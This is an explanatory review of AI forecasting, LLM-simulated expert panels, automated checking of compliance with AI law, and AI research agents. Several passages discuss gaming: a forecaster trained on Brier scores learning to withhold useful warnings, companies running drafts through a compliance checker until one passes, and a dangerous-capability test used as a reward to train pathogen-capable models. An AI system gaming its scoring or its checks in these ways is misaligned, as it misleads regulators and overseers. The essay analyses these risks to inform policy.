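Developers often test forecasters on past events so they don't have to wait months to find out whether a change helped. This works only if the system has no access to the outcome. A model may have learned it in training, or a search tool may reveal it by returning a misdated page. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't solve the problem.

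The same review casts doubt on a 2024 claim by Phan and colleagues that language models had become superhuman forecasters. Their system scored 0.093 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.095 for the human crowd (lower is better), but the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. Having already seen a few of the answers would be enough to produce such a small gap. A system that normally scores 0.14 would improve its average by 0.007 if it scored zero on the 5% of questions whose answers it had seen.

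FutureSearch guards against leaks by serving each agent pages from a stored copy of the web, with cut-off dates that the agent can't override. This doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. When Liptay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, on questions from late 2025, it appeared to use knowledge of later events. Each new generation of models therefore needs new questions. Developers can also tune a system to one set of past questions so that it does well only on those, so FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test.

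### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast that a government relies on may change the outcome it predicts, which tournament forecasts rarely do. Suppose an automated forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI company will miss a deadline for reporting an accident. The regulator sees this and calls the company, which then files on time. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better, while a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. Training on these scores would teach the system not to give useful warnings.

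Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. If ministers hear that a treaty has a 5% chance of being agreed, they may send junior officials to the talks, which may cause the talks to fail. This will matter more as institutions come to rely on the same few systems. According to The Straits Times, the British start-up Mantic already supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. If the American company lobbies harder because a rule looks likely to pass, the forecast will have influenced whether the rule passes.

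A regulator could ask for two forecasts, one assuming that it steps in and one assuming that it doesn't, but AI systems have handled such conditional forecasts less well. The regulator could also seal a random share of its forecasts until their dates had passed and judge accuracy only on those. This would give a fair score, but some warnings would go unread.

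## Estimating risks with panels of language models

Unlike forecasts in a tournament, many of the numbers in a risk assessment can never be checked against what happens. For example, nobody can observe the probability that a criminal group with access to a particular AI model would succeed in attacking a hospital, because one successful attack could happen whether the probability was 5% or 95%. Regulators and companies still need these numbers, so they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts.

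### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Suppose a regulator wants to know how likely it is that a faulty AI system will shut down a regional power grid within a year. A Delphi study would go roughly like this:

1. A facilitator sends the same briefing to every expert.
2. Each expert works alone and returns an estimate with written reasons.
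3. The facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower figures.
4. The experts revise their estimates, or keep them and explain why.
5. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle, then combines them.

Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous colleague. The written reasons also show when two experts disagree only because they read the question differently.

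A three-round study typically takes three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*), and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. One risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took years and needed several hundred experts. At that pace, an AI company that releases a model every few months would receive the risk estimates for one model after it had released the next.

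### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz use a language model for every role, including the facilitator. One model plays five experts, each with a written persona. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

In the first round, each persona reads the evidence and returns an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. A mediator, also played by a model, summarises the answers without attributing them. The personas then read the summary and revise. Persona $j$'s estimate in round $r$ is

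$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = M(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)})$$

where $M$ is the language model, $Q$ the question, $E$ the evidence, $\pi_j$ the persona and $F^{(r-1)}$ the summary of the previous round. The panel's answer is usually the mean or median of the last round's estimates. Everything in the brackets except $\pi_j$ is the same for all five panellists, and so is $M$.

Panels of language models are much faster and cheaper than panels of human experts. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, needed eight weeks and about $10,000 to get one set of estimates from human experts. Lorenz and Fritz reproduced the exercise with language models in about 11 minutes, for $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, an analyst can remove a piece of evidence to see how much the estimates depended on it, or rerun the panel when new evidence appears. Lorenz and Fritz also reran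 a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. When they added observations published after the original study, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%.

### Tests on three capability benchmarks

Nobody knows the true values of the risks, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on known results from three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. BountyBench covers 10 agents on three types of task, Cybench covers 20, and CyberGym covers 23. The researchers hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others.

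| Benchmark | Correlation with true results (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

A correlation of 1 means the estimates and the true results lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlations above come from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from February 2026, reported 0.87 to 0.95. The panels' average estimates were also well calibrated, but the personas' plausible ranges contained the true result only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

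The next test varied the evidence. With the agents' names and the benchmark's description both hidden, the correlation within each type of task was 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With both supplied, it rose to 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92. (The negative figures are less strange than they look. A panel that knows nothing will guess near the average of the visible results, and hiding a strong agent lowers that average.)

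So the estimates respond to evidence, which is a basic requirement for trusting them. But almost all of the improvement came from the agents' names, and the benchmark's description alone barely helped. A panel that sees an older Claude model's score and knows that the hidden agent uses a newer Claude model can make a good guess without knowing much about security.

Some of the agent descriptions published with the paper also contain clues to the answers. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success on Cybench is described as the highest reported. If the panel could read the description of the agent whose score was hidden, the test was easier than it appears. Simple memorisation is a less likely explanation for the panel's accuracy. When the researchers asked the models to recall Cybench results without any context, the errors were 4.2 times as large for GPT-5.1 and 2.7 times as large for Opus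 4.1.

### What a high correlation leaves untested

Correlation measures whether estimates rise and fall with the true values, but not whether they are too high or too low overall. If four risks have true probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and a panel answers 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every estimate is double the true probability. Those estimates would rank the risks correctly, but they couldn't be used to decide whether any risk exceeds a legal limit. The average errors in the table would reveal such a problem on a benchmark, but nobody can calculate them for the risks themselves.

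Large differences between types of task can also inflate a correlation. On BountyBench, agents are much better at repairing flaws than at detecting them, so predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. This is why the panels' correlation is at least 0.95 across the whole benchmark but only 0.71 within a type of task.

The benchmark tests used a single round, with no mediator and no revision. They are evidence that language models can estimate success rates, but they don't test whether a Delphi procedure improves the estimates. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed all the others and the panel had to extrapolate. This is worrying because risk assessors often need to assess AI models more capable than any yet released.

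### Comparisons with human panels

An earlier study led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI asked two human panels how likely an attacker would be to complete one step of a cyberattack with help from AI. The panels answered for five levels of AI ability, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to their simulated panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the first human panel by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Both simulated panels were closer to the first human panel than the second human panel was.

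This result is less impressive than it sounds, because wide disagreement between the human panels makes it easier for a model to be close to one of them, and nobody knows which panel was right. GPT-5.1 is 5.0 points from the first panel, which is 16.6 points from the second, so GPT-5.1 must be at least 11.6 points from the second. The result does show that GPT-5.1's answers would not have stood out among the experts' answers.

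The second comparison was with SaferAI's nine human experts, on ten quantities from a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the experts' for probabilities but not always for counts. The table gives the median estimates for the most capable AI considered. The last row is the product of the two above it.

| | Without AI | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
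| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| **Attempts per year** | **2,000** | **12,000** | **8,370** | **157,500** |

Opus 4.1's estimate of the number of attempts was about 13 times the humans' estimate. Its reasons do not explain the difference, because both models listed much the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, but gave very different numbers for them.

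The simulated panels' estimates also differed from people's on ice sheets. For 2050 under high warming, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. In all three comparisons, the models' estimates were closest to the humans' when the question was near a known baseline.

### Five personas, one model

Personas provide rather little of the variety that a human panel gets from people with different careers. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results of the earlier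 study by just 2 or 3 points.

One of the ransomware questions shows that a shared mistake can persist through discussion. The panel had to estimate the average ransom among victims who pay. The briefing gave an average payment of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts started from $550,000, as intended. With each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

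The mediator for Opus 4.1 then reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest. The persona that gave it was the only one that had read the question correctly, but it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the figure was an outlier. With GPT-5.1, the one dissenting persona kept its estimate and correctly explained the disagreement, but the other four still outvoted it. After the researchers reworded the question, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

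Lorenz and Fritz see an advantage in being able to trace the mistake and rerun the question, which would have been expensive with people. That's fair, but they learned that something was wrong from the human panel's answers. An agency that used only the simulated panel would have seen five estimates, four of them in close agreement.

Adding personas doesn't help much with such mistakes. Suppose each estimate contains an error that all personas share, with standard deviation $s$, and an error of its own, with standard deviation $u$. The error in the average of $n$ personas then has standard deviation

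$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{u^2}{n}}$$

If $s$ is 10 percentage points and $u$ is 4, one persona gives 10.8, five give 10.2, and a thousand give 10.0. Using models from several companies should reduce $s$, the shared part. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than the panel's final spread. But GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 misread the ransom question at exactly the same rate, so different models can share errors, including any slant on questions about AI policy.

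### SaferAI's risk models

Most AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do, such as how much it may help a novice with a dangerous task. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want to estimate the resulting harm instead, so that a regulator could set a limit in dollars or deaths. American aviation rules already work this way, limiting failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

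SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack. The categories allowed 560 combinations, and SaferAI modelled nine.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world without AI, using historical records where they exist.
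4. Choose measurable indicators of AI ability, for which SaferAI used benchmark tasks ranked by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw a random value for every parameter from the range of expert estimates, calculate the damage, and repeat many times to get a distribution.

Step 5 takes the most expert time. A single scenario can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and computer security. Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part, so it used human estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five personas to estimate the thousands of values SaferAI needed overall. One human expert then reviewed every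 AI-related increase the model had estimated, looking for implausible values.

There is some evidence that such a review works. Murray and colleagues gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer and twelve numbers, and a reviewer is much more likely to notice an absurd value than one that is moderately too high. The simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human experts of how much very capable AI would help attackers, whereas Opus 4.1 gave far higher estimates of the number of attackers and attempts. The direction of the error may therefore depend on which model an agency uses.

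### How moderate errors multiply

Moderate errors matter because a risk model multiplies its parameters. Take a simplified model with three of them, in which someone overestimates each by half:

| Parameter | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 300 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$67.5 million** |

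The total is $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ times too high, although a reviewer who looked at the three estimates separately might accept them all.

Unrelated errors would often cancel. Suppose three estimates are multiplied together, and each is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low by the same factor. If the errors are unrelated, all three estimates will be too high one time in eight, and the product will usually be off by a factor of only 1.5. If the errors all come from one tendency to exaggerate what AI can do, the product will be 3.4 times too high half the time.

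Murray and colleagues account for this when they use human experts. Each run of their simulation takes all its parameters from a single expert, so a pessimistic expert's high estimates stay together and widen the range of results. The technique works poorly with five personas played by one model. If the model overestimates the risks, all five personas probably will too, and the range will be narrow and too high.

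### Parameters that move together

Even perfect estimates can give the wrong total if the parameters depend on one another. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weakly or strongly useful to attackers. In the weak case there are 100 attempts a year and 10% succeed. In the strong case there are 300 and 30% succeed, because better odds attract more attackers. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average probability gives $200 \times 0.2 = 40$ successful attacks a year, but the true average of 10 and 90 is 50. The missing ten are the covariance between attempts $N$ and success probability $P$:

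$$E[NP] = E[N]\,E[P] + \mathrm{Cov}(N, P)$$

Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out this link. Their models also hold defences constant, but victims who are losing money would presumably spend more on security, which would have the opposite effect, so it isn't clear whether the totals are too high or too low. The models could include these links, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each one is.

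A simpler alternative is to describe the AI system to experts and ask them to estimate the annual damage directly. They could then account for attackers' incentives and defenders' reactions together. Murray and colleagues prefer to break the risk up, because narrow questions are easier to answer and the risk model shows which stage of an attack matters most. They concede that each expert may imagine a different attack, so that the combined estimates don't describe a coherent scenario. It seems better to use both methods and investigate any large difference between the results, and simulated panels make this inexpensive. The risk models would still need to be compared with records of real attacks, which SaferAI has not yet done.

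### What 272 human experts supplied

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew about from a list of 24, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

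On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and the estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

The independence problem appears here too. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%. If they all depended on the same underlying events, it could be as low as 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

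These probabilities aren't obviously better than a simulated panel's. The experts had no record of accurate forecasting, many had chosen to take part, and 79% came from Europe or North America. But the study also asked who should be responsible for dealing with each risk, and the experts' answers to that question have a value that simulated answers lack. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A minister can cite this as the view of people from industry, government, universities and civil society, many of whom put their names to the paper. A simulated panel can only predict what such people would say, and checking the prediction requires asking them.

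The human experts also objected to parts of the survey. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the scale measured harm only to people and institutions. Experts wrote that the question was hard to interpret, and the researchers left those ratings out of the main results. The reasoning traces of all GPT-5.1's personas mentioned that the ransom briefing was inconsistent, but each persona chose an interpretation and returned a number. Telling a simulated panel to reject unclear questions would be an easy improvement for developers to test.

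People and models can also share the work. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise the experts' written comments, which is part of the facilitator's job and easy to check against the originals. An agency with a hundred parameters to estimate and a few days of expert time could run simulated panels on all of them, then ask the experts about the ones that change the total most. It should also ask them about a few parameters chosen at random, in case the models have underestimated something important.

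## Checking compliance with AI rules

Once a legislature has turned an estimate of risk into a rule, companies have to show that they follow it. Much of this work consists of running tests, reading documents and writing reports. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O’Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that AI will make the work much cheaper, and that legislatures should take the lower cost into account in deciding when to regulate AI. O’Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so the proposal is partly an attempt at a compromise.

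### Which costs would fall

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to test models for dangerous abilities, compile the results into transparency reports, watch for security incidents, and disclose them to regulators. Agents could also follow changes in the law, turn new duties into company procedures, and train staff.

Other compliance burdens would remain. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, and if a law requires people to attack a model by hand to find flaws, someone still has to pay them. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), AI can't shorten the wait.

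Suppose a small developer spends $200,000 a year on complying with an AI law, and AI cuts the cost of its paperwork by 90%.

| Cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and records | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Human testers | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Delayed releases | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| **Total** | **$200,000** | **$128,000** |

The law is now 36% cheaper to comply with, which is a real saving but leaves most of the cost in place.

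In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts a much larger change. He thinks compliance will become so cheap that we should treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. But he counts only office work as compliance, including work that needs interpretation and judgment, and leaves out the changes in behaviour that a law requires. His definition therefore excludes the $70,000 for delayed releases. Much of his disagreement with O'Keefe and Frazier is about definitions, though they also expect larger remaining costs than he does.

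As evidence, Ohm matches duties in the EU AI Act to tasks language models do well, such as summarising datasets and writing technical documentation. This shows that a model can produce the documents, but the company also needs them to be accurate. If a lawyer has to check every line, the cost won't fall from $80,000 to $8,000.

Ohm also cites a copyright case in Hamburg. German law lets website owners refuse to let others collect their pages for data mining, if the refusal is "machine readable". The trial court accepted refusals in ordinary English because language models can now find and interpret them. In this case, cheaper compliance led a court to expect more of companies, so their total spending might not fall. Ohm worries that legislators will write needlessly complicated laws once AI can handle them.

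Ohm replies that if AI proves too unreliable for compliance work, that only strengthens the case for regulating it. He may be right, but compliance would then still be expensive, and legislators couldn't dismiss complaints about the cost.

### How well language models judge compliance

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can tell if an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. The Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, before selling them. One estimate puts the cost at €7,500 per system.

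Companies rarely publish the technical documents that assessors read, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. The model invented systems for eight uses, devised plausible ways for each to break one of five articles of the Act, and wrote documentation that showed the problem without stating it outright. A third of the excerpts were meant to describe compliant systems. Six annotators (two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student) scored how likely each system was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Three of them read each excerpt.

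One excerpt described a system for predicting traffic hazards that was trained mostly on data from wealthy city centres. Outlying districts had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underrated hazards there. The annotators scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with the Act's data rules, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 3.

Ten models from 2024 and 2025 scored all 120 excerpts. The table compares the scores from four of these models with the annotators' median score. The version of kappa used here penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

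| Model | Kappa | Scored higher than the annotators | Scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

The weaker models' leniency is a serious fault. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that wrongly passing a system is an especially harmful error because nobody then repairs it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate overall. The same leniency appears in cybersecurity, where *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models generally rated risks lower than human experts did.

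Marino and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace an individual annotator. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. Newer models may well do better.

However, the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and one excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. No court had yet interpreted the Act, and the technical standards that will explain its duties were unfinished. A model that matches the median annotator may therefore be wrong about the law.

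The benchmark's biggest limitation is that the model writing the excerpts was instructed to avoid violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documents. The traffic company, for instance, reports the 12% figure that counts against it. A real company that wanted to pass could leave that figure out, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a language model would notice.

### How well they know the law

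*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested an easier skill, answering 110 questions about the Act. The company regenold invited developers to enter tools built for regulatory work and compared the five entries with three off-the-shelf systems. Only two of the five consistently outperformed the off-the-shelf systems overall.

The two specialist tools won mainly because they gave shorter answers and more precise citations. They were hardly more accurate, answering 89% and 90% of questions fully correctly, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5 with a simple search through the Act. When a simulated user challenged each answer, GPT-5.5 stayed at 89% and the specialist tools fell to 86% and 87%.

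The errors were often omissions. One question concerned a contractor that adapts an AI system for a region's gas supply and runs it under its own brand. The contractor has duties both as the system's provider and as its user, but in 39 of 48 gradings the answer didn't cover both. Tools also often cited the right article but not the paragraph. Some apparent errors were matters of taste, as when the answer key had "no" and a tool wrote "not necessarily".

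The questions covered the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. In July the EU changed several deadlines and added new prohibitions, so a tool that answered every question correctly in May could have given a company wrong answers by August.

### A tool that maps systems to risks and controls

IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus is a set of open-source tools for an earlier stage of compliance, deciding which risks a company needs to control. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, explain how it works. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions:

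1. The bank describes the chatbot and what it is for.
2. A language model compares the description with IBM's list of AI risks and picks out the relevant ones, such as invented answers.
3. A database links each risk to the matching entry in other lists, including the one from NIST.
4. The database suggests controls. Some are programs that run alongside the chatbot to detect problems such as biased answers, and others are management steps taken from NIST's guidance.

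The tools can also help staff to fill in the questionnaires that companies often require before they put a model into use.

IBM says that many of its business customers have used the list of risks, so there is demand for it. But the main text of the paper doesn't report how often the tool overlooks a risk or recommends a control that fails. A similar tool, *LITMUS* (2026), searches scientific papers for evidence that a risk applies to a particular use of AI. In one check, it matched the majority view of human reviewers in 49 of 50 cases, but it does poorly on risks that few researchers have studied, which are likely to include new ones. Neither result shows whether companies that use such tools have fewer accidents.

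### Rules that wait for the tools

O'Keefe and Frazier propose adding "automatability triggers" to some AI rules, so that the rules take effect only when AI can cheaply do most of the work of complying. A legislature could then pass a rule now, and companies would know it was coming without having to pay today's compliance costs.

Their example is a bill against exporting the weights of models that would make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. Finding out whether a model can do this currently takes a lot of expert labour, so the bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every company the bill covers, and produce an easy-to-understand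 summary. The figures are illustrative.

The accuracy requirement is hard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a test would have to catch all 299 out of 299 it was tried on. There are nowhere near that many models known to help novices engineer pathogens, and building them for this purpose would be reckless, so even an excellent test might never qualify.

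A trigger seems better suited to rules with many past cases. For example, a hypothetical AI Incident Act might require companies to report serious AI accidents within 72 hours. The main work would be reading customer complaints to find the accidents, which AI could do.

| Question | What the Act says |
|---|---|
| Who certifies a tool? | A public laboratory, within 90 days of an application |
| What is the test? | 300 real accidents and 3,000 harmless complaints, labelled by three specialists and kept secret |
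| What is a pass? | At most 8 missed accidents and 30 false alarms |
| What may it cost? | $20,000 a year per company, with at least two suppliers |
| How long does certification last? | One year, or until the law changes |
| What if no tool qualifies? | The duty takes effect on 1 January 2029 anyway |

A tool that misses 8 accidents out of 300 very probably misses fewer than 5% of accidents overall, provided that the test cases resemble those in actual use. The limit on false alarms is stricter, at 1%, because harmless complaints are much more common. A company with 50,000 complaints a year would still have about 500 false alarms to read, which would take 42 hours at five minutes each. The price limit should include that time.

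The specialists would sometimes disagree about what counts as a serious accident, as the annotators did about the AI Act. If they disagree often, the legislature should define the term more clearly before blaming the tools.

### Could a trigger delay urgent rules?

Under O'Keefe and Frazier's model clause, the rule never takes effect if no tool qualifies, and nothing forces the Secretary to certify a tool that does. In a shorter version of the argument, Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they concede that an administration hostile to regulation could use this to delay the rule for a long time. The Incident Act addresses the problem by requiring a laboratory to make the decision by a deadline and by setting a date when the duty starts regardless.

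With the fixed date, companies lose the guarantee that compliance will be cheap. A good date is also hard to choose because nobody knows how fast AI will progress. But a date that turns out to be a year late is still better than no date. Choosing one means deciding how much risk to accept, which an accuracy test can't determine.

The Lawfare article also argues that waiting is less dangerous than it sounds, because AI that is too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk too, at least where the risk grows with general ability. This is fairly persuasive for incident reports but much less so for the pathogen bill, because a model could become able to help a novice years before anyone has a reliable automated test for that ability. The article accepts that some risks will arrive before the tools do, and a trigger looks like a mistake for rules about those risks.

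A legislature could also split a rule in two, requiring companies to keep accident records immediately, which is cheap, and to search and report them once a tool qualifies. The records would be available for testing the tools.

### Satisfying the checker

A company that knows which tool will check its compliance can tailor its documentation to that tool. It might run draft after draft through the checker until one passes, without making the product any safer. If the checker wrongly passes 5% of bad drafts, and its mistakes are independent, a company that tries 20 bad drafts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

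The temptation grows if passing brings legal benefits. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved tool properly could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume they had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. Companies that misled or manipulated the tool would lose this protection, which is reasonable, but someone has to discover the manipulation. They also mention a stronger version, in which using the tool would protect a company from negligence suits altogether, but this would be unwise for now given how the tested models performed.

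Regulators can make gaming harder by requiring suppliers to record every draft and by checking some companies with a different tool. They also need to know that the information going into the checker is true. Marino and Lane say that a checker's inputs must be complete, current and verifiable, and that verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access to their data is still unsolved. For incident reports, a fairly simple safeguard is to compare a random sample of the original complaints with what the company reported.

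Some tools could also be dangerous if misused. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that someone who wanted a model that could engineer pathogens might use the automated test to train one, rewarding the model whenever it scored as more dangerous. Offering the test to every covered company, as their clause requires, increases that risk.

### Who would build the tools?

Companies subject to an ordinary rule want compliance tools because the tools save them money. O'Keefe and Frazier expect a trigger, which delays a rule until a compliance tool exists, to encourage development too, by showing that there will be a market. But a trigger also gives the regulated companies a reason not to build the tool. The rule costs them nothing until a tool exists, so an AI company that builds a good one makes the rule take effect for itself and its competitors.

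Independent suppliers don't have this conflict, but their market may be small. If the pathogen bill covered 50 companies and each tested four models a year, the $10,000 limit would cap suppliers' combined revenue at $2 million a year, which might not cover the cost of developing the test. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments or charities could promise to buy a tool once it works, pay for data and computing power, or arrange early access to restricted models. A fixed start date for the rule would also help, because companies that expect to face it would rather have a tool than do the work by hand.

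Outside funding may make more difference for compliance tools whose rules aren't yet in force. Tools for the EU AI Act already have commercial suppliers, so a funder could probably speed up the arrival of better ones only slightly. A tool for a future rule may have no customers, and if the rule takes effect only once the tool is available, finishing the tool a year earlier could bring the rule into force a year earlier too.

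### If only companies automate

Regulators would benefit if companies automated their compliance reports, even if the regulators had no AI of their own. Lawfare notes that companies often submit inaccurate or outdated information and agencies often lack the resources to pursue them. If reports cost companies almost nothing to produce, a regulator could ask for them every month instead of every year.

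The regulator would then have to read the reports. Suppose 200 companies each send a 40-page report once a year, and an official reads 40 pages an hour. Reading them all would take 200 hours a year, while monthly reports would take 2,400, which is more than a full-time job. The regulator would have more recent information but might examine less of it, and companies might notice that it was checking less.

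O'Keefe and Frazier therefore want regulators to automate too. AI could draft many versions of a rule and analyse companies' comments on each. It could also answer a company's questions about the law almost immediately, and officials would see the company's confidential information only if a dispute arose later. These are still proposals. The UK government already uses Consult, a tool for sorting consultation replies, but it doesn't judge whether anyone has broken a rule, so its results are weak evidence about enforcement.

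A regulator that uses the same model as the companies it supervises would probably miss the same problems they do, much as simulated experts running on one model share mistakes. Under the Incident Act, the regulator could use a different model to compare every company's reports with a sample of the original complaints. An official would then look only at accidents that appeared in the complaints but not in the reports. Reading one complaint is usually enough to tell whether the company should have reported the accident.

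## Answering open research and strategy questions

An answer to "Should governments slow down AI development?" is harder to check than a judgment about whether a company should have reported an accident, which an official can verify by reading the complaint. The most direct evidence on whether AI can handle open questions comes from AI research, where experts can at least inspect the experiments.

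### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, gave it to an AI agent, and asked the original authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. There were two questions:

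- **Personas.** Language models have stable habits of behaviour, such as being cheerful or cautious. Can researchers break these habits down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights?
- **Failing predictions.** Some AI models make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records, and their accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the old. Can someone build an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has really dropped, using features peculiar to these models?

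Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1.

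The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, thought this measure might be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. By the paper's own account, changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique, so Africa couldn't see what problem the method solved.

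The other agent considered six approaches to the alarm and rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it began writing a paper to argue that signals from inside the model don't help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In his experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work, but a few failures are little evidence about the signals it hadn't tried. The agent also proposed an alarm that didn't use the model's internals. Nguyen found it almost identical to earlier methods, and its score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data (0.5 is no better than guessing).

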